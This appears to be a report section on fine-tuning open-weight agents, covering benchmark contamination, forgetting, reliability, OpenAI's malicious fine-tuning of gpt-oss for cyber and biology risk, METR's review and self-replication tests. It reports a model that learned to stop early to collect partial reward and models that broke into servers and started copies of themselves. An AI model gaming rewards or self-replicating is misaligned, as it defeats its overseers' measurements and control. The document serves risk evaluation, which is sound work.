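Yao and colleagues explain this by distinguishing skills from behaviours. A skill lets an agent carry out one step correctly, such as writing a search command. A behaviour is a pattern over several steps, such as exploring before acting or abandoning an approach that keeps failing. They propose that pre-training and SFT supply most of the skills, while RL changes how the agent combines them. To test this, they used either the skills or the behaviours in an agent's run to predict whether it had solved the task. After RL, predictions based on behaviours ranked a random success above a random failure 74% of the time, compared with about 55% for skills and 50% for guessing.

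This supports their account but doesn't prove it, since successful runs may look more orderly because the task was going well. The held-out tasks also came from the same generated collection as the training tasks. If the account is right, practice on ordinary tasks can help an agent make better use of what it already knows in a new field, but won't teach it much of the technical knowledge it lacks.

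### Contaminated and flawed tests

A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the answers, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February, 18 months after introducing it. Three experts had reviewed each of the original tasks, but serious problems remained.

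OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. In about 49, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to add support for Python type hints, but its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In about 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the instructions.

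OpenAI also looked for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the exact fix or wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but that the software's developers had added in a later version. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*, and runs only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own systems.

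These faults affect a gain less than they affect a single score, because a test that rejects correct solutions usually lowers the scores both before and after fine-tuning. Even if none of the 82 faulty tasks were solvable, a model could still score about 84%, well above the 38% to 62% that the Qwen fine-tunes reached.

Contamination could inflate the gain itself, however. Suppose the base model memorized a project's repair during pre-training but can't operate the harness. Fine-tuning on other projects would teach it to operate the harness and so let it use the memorized repair, raising its score without much improvement in debugging. Excluding test tasks from the fine-tuning data doesn't prevent this, because the model memorized the repair before its release.

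The SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and Nemotron-Terminal teams took steps to keep test material out of their training data. Raoof and colleagues describe no such step, although one of their four main sources was SWE-smith.

An agent can also find the answer during the test, because a software project's version history may contain the fix it is supposed to write. Tao and colleagues noticed their teacher model looking there, so they removed later changes from the history in real tasks and the whole history from tasks with inserted bugs. In a trial of 100 tasks, the share of valid runs then fell from 31% to 30%. This suggests that looking up answers wasn't the main source of the teacher's success, but the trial was too small to show how much the practice had inflated other teams' scores. Tao and colleagues' own benchmark results exclude this shortcut.

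Results on other tasks are the best evidence that models did more than remember the repairs. Ahmad and colleagues' fine-tune of Qwen3-30B-A3B gained about 10 points on SWE-bench Verified, about 8 on SWE-bench Pro and 24 on SWE-bench Multilingual. If most of the improvement had come from remembered Python repairs, the gains on the last two tests should have been much smaller. But those tests also use public code, so memory could still explain some of the gains. In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in Verified and recommended it as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July.

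Terminal-Bench is a useful further check because people wrote its tasks by hand instead of taking them from past repairs. It had faults too, and version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks. In tests by Raoof and colleagues, the revision raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by only 3 points, from 40.1% to 43.1%. The corrections therefore can't explain TerminalHorizon's gain of almost 14 points on the revised version, which was measured against a fresh baseline.

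Independent tests have matched some published scores more closely than others. Raoof and colleagues measured 51.0% for the larger SWE-Lego model, close to the reported 52.6%. For OpenSWE-32B, another repair specialist, they measured 44.0% on their 100-task selection, compared with a published 62.4% on the full set. Their own model scored about the same on both sets, so the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the difference. They used a harness configuration from the OpenSWE team but couldn't confirm that every detail matched.

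### Imitation without competence

An older objection to distillation itself comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed little or no progress towards ChatGPT's ability on tasks that the training answers did not cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from building better base models than from imitating closed ones.

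Agent benchmarks are much harder to pass by style alone, because a confident explanation doesn't help if the repaired program still crashes. The students described earlier closed 40% to 90% of the gap with their teachers on tests that run code, so they learned more than how to sound competent. But two parts of the 2023 argument still apply. SWE-Lego's smaller model improved little on work its training didn't cover, and Alibaba's newer base model outperformed the best fine-tunes of its predecessor.

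Checks that run code can also be flawed, rewarding a shortcut or penalizing a correct solution. Yao and colleagues used written criteria to inspect the tasks that Ivison and colleagues generated for TMax, and found at least one quality problem in more than 60% of them. Yao's team did not run the tasks for this inspection and may have misclassified some. They also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500.

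Training on this smaller set with TMax's RL method produced larger gains than TMax had reported. Across models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gain over the base model was on average 106% larger on OpenThoughts-TBLite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The team used TMax's published scores for the comparison and changed a few settings because of limited resources, so better tasks may not explain the whole difference.

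An earlier experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how a rising score can conceal a loss of skill. They trained a model on tasks from another collection, TermiGen, with the reward

r = 0.5 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × bonus for passing all of them.

In one training run, the reward gave partial credit. An agent that passed eight of ten tests received 0.4, even if it then stopped and declared the task complete. An all-or-nothing reward would have given it zero. The model's reward and its score on similar tasks both rose during training, but its results on outside benchmarks fell. Its outputs had become shorter, and the team concluded that it had mainly learned to stop early.

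The same reward improved results on outside benchmarks when the model first went through SFT on a wider range of tasks. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model with more of the necessary skills relies less on shortcuts. The wider set was also almost six times as large, with about 78,000 runs compared with 13,600, so its size may have contributed. Scores on tasks that resemble the training set are not enough to tell the useful model from the one that learned to stop.

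### Forgetting

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that store a model's earlier abilities, so improving a model at one task can make it worse at another. In tests by Raoof and colleagues, the clearest large drop was in the 32-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues trained on SWE-smith. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.0% to 40.7%, while its function-calling score fell from 60.4% to 40.9%. SA-SWE improved at software repair but fell from 28.9% to 17.3% on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test in six programming languages. Nemotron-Terminal lost 4 points on the same test.

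Some of these losses may come from a change of harness. For example, the function-calling scores before and after SWE-smith training come from different harnesses. DeepSWE's fall from 7.5% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench is uncertain because it amounts to only about seven fewer successes in 267 attempts. Raoof and colleagues give two code-editing scores for the smaller SWE-Lego model, 3.7% and 17.5%, so it is unclear whether the model does better or worse than its base model, which scored 11.7%.

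Agent training does not always make a model forget other skills. OpenThoughts-Agent improved on all seven benchmarks, and TerminalHorizon's mathematics scores did not fall. Poor training data may do more damage than specialisation itself, as Wu and colleagues found with old public runs.

Yao and colleagues also found that RL left a model's range of terminal skills largely intact. They had GPT-5.4 record which of 60 skills appeared in the model's attempts at 589 tasks before and after RL. Skills that often appeared together before RL still did so afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83. The set of skills the model used for a given task changed much more. The analysis covered only terminal tasks, so it can't rule out losses in languages, general knowledge or other abilities those tasks don't require.

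### Reliability

An average score doesn't show whether a model solves the same tasks every time. Let pᵢ be the chance that it solves task i in one attempt. With k independent attempts at each task, the expected shares are:

solved every time = average of pᵢᵏ

solved at least once = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

OpenThoughts-Agent's score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified could reflect very different levels of reliability. If every task had a 54% chance of success, the model would solve 16% of tasks in all three of three attempts and 90% in at least one. If it always solved 54% of the tasks and never solved the others, both figures would be 54%. Raoof and colleagues ran each task three times but reported the average, so their headline scores don't distinguish these cases.

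Raoof and colleagues found that RL raised Qwen3-8B's success rate across 300 attempts at software repairs from 19% to 33%. Among attempts that finished without an error or a timeout, however, the success rate fell from 65% to 54%. These figures imply that the share of attempts that finished roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%. The researchers explain that the newly finished attempts tended to be on harder tasks. The trained model was more useful overall, but users had less reason to trust a repair it finished.

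Individual steps did not become more reliable either, as the share of tool calls that produced an error rose from 31.6% to 35.8%. Even so, on the 100 tasks in this comparison, the model solved 18 that it had previously failed and failed only one that it had previously solved.

Yao and colleagues found that rewarding a model for checking its work before finishing did not improve its scores. They added the reward because successful runs more often included such a check. The model did check more often, but it may have learned to perform checks that revealed nothing useful. A small penalty for repeating nearly the same command and getting nearly the same output did raise the scores, so teaching an agent to abandon an approach that isn't working may help more than rewarding it for checking its work.

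Making several attempts at a task can compensate for a model's unreliability if something can identify the successful ones. Tao and colleagues had their models make 16 attempts at each task and used another trained model, which had no access to the hidden tests, to choose one. The score rose from 42.2% to 49.6% for the smaller model and from 52.6% to 58.8% for the larger one. A person who can directly test whether an attempt worked doesn't need a model to choose.

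### Someone who needs only one capability

For someone who uses a model for one task, forgetting matters only if the model loses something the task depends on. The smaller SWE-Lego model's poor finance score would not matter to someone who only wants to repair Python software. But a model trained to find security weaknesses could still fail if it became worse at calling tools or lost knowledge of a programming language it needed.

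Contamination is more of a problem for people who judge a model by its public scores than for people who use it, since users will soon discover whether it can handle problems it hasn't seen. Poor training checks can affect users directly, because the resulting model may stop early or exploit a shortcut instead of doing the job.

The most serious limit is missing knowledge of the narrow task itself, because general agent training is unlikely to supply it.

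How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding a weakness in a program on each attempt. Someone who can test a private copy 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Against a live system whose operators respond to the first failed attempt, the chance stays close to 5%. If the agent fails because it doesn't know the technique, repeating the attempt won't help in either case.

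## Fine-tuning a model before release to find its ceiling

A developer can fine-tune a model for a dangerous task before releasing its weights, to see how far the score rises. Tse and colleagues consider this step necessary for any open-weight release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what others could get the model to do. OpenAI took this step with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. The model hardly improved at breaking into computer systems, although outside teams have raised other models' scores on ordinary agent tasks by 14 to 25 points.

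### The assumed attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted to know whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, defines "High" models as those that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm.

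The imagined attacker knows machine learning well, has good RL software, can collect training data on the dangerous task and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI continued training a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the RL system it uses for its reasoning models.

The assumed seven-figure budget is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost between $5.3 million and $6.3 million at the rental prices of $2.50 to $3 an hour used earlier. An attacker at the top of the assumed range could therefore pay for the computing of a complete training run, but would mainly lack the expertise, the data and the money for failed experiments.

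### Training on security challenges

OpenAI took capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions and sorted them into high-school, university and professional levels, leaving some uncategorised. It trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges drawn from the high-school, university and uncategorised groups, and kept the professional ones for the final test. It used Cybench, a separate public set of challenges, to decide when to stop training.

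The model worked in a terminal with common security tools and could also browse the web. Because solutions to many public challenges are online, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to search for sites that hosted them, then blocked those sites. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag and most pages that contained its name. They did not see the model use the browser to cheat.

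The model scored slightly higher on professional challenges after training, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI puts the trained model 3 percentage points below o3, a closed model it had judged well short of High capability in cybersecurity.

The harder test used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In each, the agent had to find several weaknesses and combine them to reach a goal. OpenAI expected that a security professional could solve all five. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any network even with a rough plan.

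OpenAI tried several methods besides RL. For supervised fine-tuning, it recorded an internal precursor of o3 solving training challenges and kept the successful runs. Training gpt-oss on these runs did not help, either as recorded or after gpt-oss had reworded every message in its own style. Letting the model propose several next actions at each step and choose the best brought only a small improvement. Wallace and colleagues report that none of these methods added more than four points.

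Repeated attempts would eventually raise the score. To estimate how many an attacker would need, Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α describes how much a repeated attempt adds. If α is 1, attempts are independent. If α is below 1, later attempts tend to fail where earlier ones did. For example, if p were 10%, a 75% chance of at least one success would take 14 attempts when α is 1 and 174 when α is 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve reached 75% after 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts offline, but probably not on a live system without being noticed.

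### Larger gains in biology

The same approach improved the biology scores considerably. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, and trained it with a web browser and expert data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline. Part of the measured gain therefore came from ability the model already had.

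The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had added data to improve this skill. Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on their other three main tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser.

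OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology material out of gpt-oss's pre-training data. To see whether this limited the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data contained about twice as much biology. Once neither model refused, they scored about the same. This suggests that an attacker wouldn't quickly gain much from further pre-training on biology. But the evidence is indirect, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might help more than RL did.

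OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI also compared the model with existing open-weight models and judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk in biology. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could already do with them.

### Why the security score barely moved

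Wallace and colleagues partly attribute the difference between biology and security to the source of the biology gains, which came mostly from browsing and fewer refusals. In security, the original model never refused, and browsing helped little. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

In the failures they examined, the model misjudged how long commands could run, waited on slow ones, made errors in tool calls, dropped promising approaches and guessed at answers instead of continuing. These are general weaknesses in agents rather than gaps in security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on security tasks added little.

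Qwen3.5-27B is a useful test of this explanation because Alibaba had also trained it for agentic work before release. Yet its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 14 points when the TerminalHorizon team fine-tuned it on long runs. The fine-tuning also seemed to reduce the model's tendency to give up early, one of the failures OpenAI saw in gpt-oss.

Extensive agentic training before release therefore doesn't show that a model has reached its limit. OpenAI may well be right that general habits were holding gpt-oss back, but then the natural next step was to train it on long tasks of many kinds and test it on security. OpenAI instead trained it on security challenges, most of which need fewer steps than attacking a network.

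The two models might still differ in how much further training could improve them. OpenAI may have done more agentic training than Alibaba, but neither company has published enough about its training to compare. Terminal-Bench is not a hacking test, although the fine-tuned Qwen model improved on the benchmark's security tasks. Several features of OpenAI's experiment could also explain part of the result.

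OpenAI's set of 264 challenges was much smaller than the 13,565 terminal tasks that Ivison and colleagues used for RL, but size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Du and colleagues raised a model's medal rate in machine-learning competitions by 15 points with teacher runs on only 313 tasks, though those tasks were more varied and each allowed hours of experiments. OpenAI's set covered cryptography well but had no examples of previously unknown weaknesses in real software. The model was also already good at high-school challenges before training. With RL methods that compare attempts with one another, a model learns little from tasks it nearly always solves, so the useful part of the set may have been much smaller than 264.

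The runs used for SFT came from a precursor of o3, and o3 was only 3 points ahead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss model on professional challenges. If the precursor was no better than o3, gpt-oss had little to gain by copying it. The Qwen3.5-27B fine-tunes described earlier closed about 40% of the gap with their teachers, but Qwen3.5-27B started 28 points behind one of those teachers, Qwen3.7-Max, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Closing 40% of a five-point gap would add only two points, which OpenAI could not have told from noise. The lack of a much stronger teacher may be the best explanation for why SFT failed, though it doesn't explain why RL added so little.

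Off-policy data, meaning runs recorded from another model, leaves out the student's own mistakes. OpenAI's rewording trial didn't fix this, because it reworded each message but kept the teacher's actions. But RL trained gpt-oss on its own attempts and hardly helped either, so the mismatch can't be the main reason why training helped so little.

**Noise and the measure.** OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The Terminal-Bench scores give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The two measures can respond very differently to the same improvement:

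| Success in one attempt, before and after | Success within 12 attempts, before and after | Gain in one attempt | Gain within 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 93% to 99.8% | 20 points | 7 points |
| 5% to 10% | 46% to 72% | 5 points | 26 points |
| 1% to 2% | 11% to 22% | 1 point | 10 points |

These invented cases assume independent attempts. Pass@12 understates progress on challenges the model already solves fairly often and overstates progress on those it rarely solves. OpenAI's result is good evidence that training enabled the model to solve few new professional challenges. It is weaker evidence that the model became no more reliable on those it could already solve, and greater reliability would matter to an attacker with only one try.

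The error bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges, because Wallace and colleagues calculated them by resampling the attempts at each challenge. Such a test could easily miss a real gain of a few points.

The model scored 0% on the simulated networks before and after training, so the scores don't show whether it got closer to success. Partial credit for each step would have been more informative. The scores also don't rule out rare successes. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test. If that means 30 on each network, a model with a true success rate of up to about 10% on one network would still fail all 30 trials there at least 4% of the time. The model is unlikely to have had a 10% success rate on all five networks, because it would then probably have succeeded at least once in 150 trials.

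Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their harnesses simple. They cite earlier work in which better harnesses tracked progress and delegated subtasks to other agents. Their experiment shows that one well-equipped team, using the tasks and teacher it had in 2025, could not quickly make gpt-oss much better at security challenges. Someone could test whether general habits were the obstacle by training gpt-oss on long runs of ordinary work and measuring its success on the same professional challenges, in one attempt and in twelve.

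### AI research and self-proliferation

The Preparedness Framework tracks a third danger, AI self-improvement. A model has High capability here if it would help OpenAI as much as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model was far from the threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to improve the relevant skills much, noting that its original RL training already included many software and research tasks.

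OpenAI tested the released model and a non-refusing version on software and research benchmarks. The released model solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified at its highest reasoning setting. It scored two points below o4-mini on a test of whether models can reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff.

Alibaba had promoted Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for agentic coding, but Du and colleagues later nearly doubled its medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite through fine-tuning. This result casts doubt on the expectation that such skills would hardly improve. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 412 teacher runs from machine-learning tasks and 224 from scientific tasks, leaving out competitions that overlapped with the benchmark.

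The improvement carried over to a harness the team had not built and to several other kinds of research:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench Lite in Claude Code, share of competitions with a medal | 42.4% | 69.7% |
| NatureBench Lite, share of published results matched or beaten | 40% | 70% |
| NatureBench Lite, share of published results clearly beaten | 0% | 50% |
| Improving a harness for a small model, that model's score on new mathematics problems | 23.3% | 43.7% |
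| MLS-Bench-Lite, average score for improving parts of algorithms | 0.322 | 0.425 |

NatureBench Lite has only ten tasks, so its percentages are rough. In the harness test, the agent wrote a program that called GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to solve competition problems. The original Qwen model's program did slightly worse than taking the most common of five answers, which scored 24.8%. The fine-tuned model's program did much better, although it called the small model more often. On MLS-Bench-Lite, the fine-tuned model improved on ten of 12 selected tasks, tied on one and did worse on one.

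A competition to identify birds from sound recordings shows what RL added. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The version with only supervised training improved from 0.60 to 0.88. The version with RL improved from 0.58 to 0.964 by trying stronger ways of representing the sound and then adjusting how it trained its classifier. Du and colleagues chose this example, so it may not be typical, but the RL version did better here because it improved more after its first attempt.

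The model that Liu and colleagues trained also improved greatly on PaperBench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used to assess self-improvement. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on a subset of ten papers, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

These results don't show that a fine-tuned gpt-oss would have reached High capability in 2025. Du and colleagues used a newer base model and teacher models that did not exist then, and winning medals in old competitions is far from doing an engineer's job. OpenAI may have been right about the threshold. But it argued that an agent already trained on such work has little left to gain, and that argument now looks weak. A fine-tuning experiment would have been better evidence than a judgement.

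Training for AI research seems to help less with security. After Liu and colleagues trained a model with RL on research papers, its gain on the security benchmark SEC-bench was small enough to be due to chance. That model had not trained on security challenges, while OpenAI's had trained almost entirely on them. Neither experiment combined general agent training with security practice.

OpenAI reported no fine-tuning for self-proliferation either, and did not list it separately among the three categories of danger it tracked. The simulated networks required some of the same skills, such as gaining access to another machine, but not acquiring money, copying the model or keeping it running. The model's low score on them is therefore only indirect evidence about self-proliferation.

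### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers called highly urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory protocols, created a new biology test and tried the harness in which the model chooses among several proposed actions. It declined to extend that harness to all its tests because it expected little further improvement.

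METR published an account of its review in October 2025. It had reviewed the method and results but had not tested the model independently or assessed whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI had first shown the reviewers a draft of the paper, details of the training data and records of an earlier trial on o4-mini, and asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but it says its conclusions did not change.

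METR made 17 of the recommendations:

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

According to METR, OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted. The difference may come from the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High capability, which METR considered only partly addressed. It was one of six that METR called highly urgent, and METR counted the other five as implemented.

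The overall conclusion is hard to check because OpenAI did not share its biology thresholds or the reasons for them, though it told METR that it had set them in advance. OpenAI describes the final decision as a broad judgement that also considers possible threats and safeguards. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a higher ProtocolQA score would have changed the decision.

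METR also pointed out a case that OpenAI had excluded. A company with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up, might retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the new weights. An attacker could then start from that model.

Testing one attacker with one budget cannot account for the improvements that can accumulate as different groups build on each other's models. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers consider the whole range of modified versions that might follow a release, including fine-tuned versions, combinations of several models, and smaller models distilled from the original.

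### Later tests

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text according to a written policy. OpenAI explains in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that it considered the earlier worst-case tests still valid for these models because it had used no additional biology or cybersecurity data.

That inference is reasonable for models trained to classify text, but it would be less safe for a model fine-tuned on long agent runs. The TerminalHorizon results suggest that such training can improve performance on security tasks without focusing on them, so a lack of security data in the training set would not be enough to justify reusing an old result.

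In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling, an open-weight model that has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them per token. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of tests before release: the company's own, trials by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to find the model's worst-case capabilities. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI looked for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

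Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions of the model with refusals suppressed, which the company used to estimate what Inkling could do without its safeguards. The company concluded that the release would not add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The model card gives no scores for these versions and does not describe training them to become better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The published account of Inkling therefore gives less information about what a determined attacker could achieve, even though Inkling is newer and much larger than gpt-oss.

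Inkling was a capable agent as released, scoring 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but GLM-5.2, an open-weight model already available, scored 82.7% in the same comparison. Thinking Machines Lab could reasonably argue that an attacker who wanted the best open-weight agent would choose another model, but that argument depends on what others have released, not on how capable Inkling could become with further training. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases justified this way could reach a dangerous level, even if each model is only slightly better than the last.

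Before publishing a model's weights, companies can also learn from what outsiders achieve by fine-tuning it. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune a model with their own data and training methods while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company proposes using such a service as a stage between ordinary online access and open weights, since the provider can monitor customers and withdraw access. If vetted security teams tried to improve a model this way, the developer would see the results of many datasets and methods instead of relying on one internal attempt.

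## What a low pre-release score shows once fine-tuning is allowed for

A low score on a dangerous-capability test supports publishing a model's weights only if the score is close to the model's true success rate and that rate stays low after outsiders train the model further. A few failed attempts do not establish either condition.

### How little a zero rules out

Suppose a model fails a task in ten independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, ten failures in a row have probability (1 − p)¹⁰. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out only the rates at which so many failures would happen less than 5% of the time. After n failures, the highest rate still compatible with the result is

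p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten attempts, this is about 26%. A model with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes the same chance of success in every attempt, but tests usually contain tasks of different difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between estimating how an agent does on a fixed list of tasks and estimating how it would do on the wider range of tasks the list represents. The second estimate matters more for safety, because an attacker can look for a target the model happens to be good at.

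### Measuring partial progress

Running a long task 300 times is expensive, and a zero looks the same whether the agent failed at the first step or the last. Partial credit shows how far the agent got. For example, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research told each model to break into a server, copy its own weights and harness there, and start a working copy of itself. They recorded eight milestones along the way. The servers were easy targets, each with one known type of weakness and no further defences. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

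| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The first model's score of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to 11%. Its milestone results show that it often completed the break-in, then failed at copying files and setting up a server, which are ordinary system administration tasks. A developer who saw only the zero would not know that the model often got halfway through the task.

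Refusals also lowered Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's score. It refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its nine successes are 7% of all runs but 19% of the runs in which it tried.

Google DeepMind used milestones in its 2024 self-proliferation tests. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* describes the procedure. If an agent never completed a task, the testers divided it into steps and started the agent at each step as if it had already finished the earlier ones. For a task that required a Bitcoin wallet, the steps were downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product

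P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ after M₁) × P(M₃ after M₂) × …

If an agent passes each of a task's two milestones 5% of the time, it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. A hundred full runs would have a 78% chance of producing no successes, and about 95 of them would fail at the first milestone. Testing each milestone separately 100 times takes about as much compute and, in a simulation, estimated the completion rate with 9.5 times less variance than full runs did.

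When an agent fails at every milestone, what its score implies about repeated attempts depends on whether the agent is assumed to keep its progress after a failure. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of the four milestones in a DeepMind task called "Implement paper". DeepMind put the chance that one complete run would succeed at below 1 in 2,700. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) used the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make while the risk of it completing the task stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, the limit is 169 if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

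The lower number is more relevant to open weights. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can save the state of a task after each success and restart from there, and some achievements, such as a funded wallet, last without being saved. Even the limit of ten attempts holds only if the agent does no better in use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, and fine-tuning after release would make it do better.

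Milestone estimates also tend to be too low. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared them with the results of 100 full runs on each of ten harmless tasks. The true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on one task when a run had to pass every milestone in order, but on seven when only the final answer counted. In the second case, the milestone method consistently underestimated the agents, which had skipped steps, changed the order or found routes the testers had not expected. A real attacker cares only about the final result, so a product of milestone rates isn't a safe upper limit.

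For milestones the agent never passed, DeepMind measured how much help it needed, in "expert bits". The model proposed several next actions, which the testers ranked by the probability the model gave them. An expert then chose the first that seemed likely to make progress. Choosing the action ranked i cost

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits,

or 1 bit for the first action, 2.6 for the second and 6.8 for the tenth. A total of b bits corresponds to an estimated success probability of 2^(−b).

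That conversion is unreliable because even a step the agent would always get right counts as one bit of help. Ten such steps reduce the estimate to about 0.1%, although the agent would almost certainly complete them. Højmark and colleagues found little correlation between these estimates and actual success rates. The bits could still be useful for comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning. If the same expert had to supply 40 bits of help before training and 20 afterwards, the model would have made progress even if it still scored zero. Results from different experts would be harder to compare.

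RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, tests the components of self-replication separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, installing a model on new machines and keeping it running there. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups.

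AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models did so more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at copying themselves and staying in place. A tester can therefore see which parts a model still lacks, which a single score for the whole job wouldn't show. But the tasks are simplified, and the benchmark doesn't require an agent to combine them. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself.

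### What fine-tuning might add

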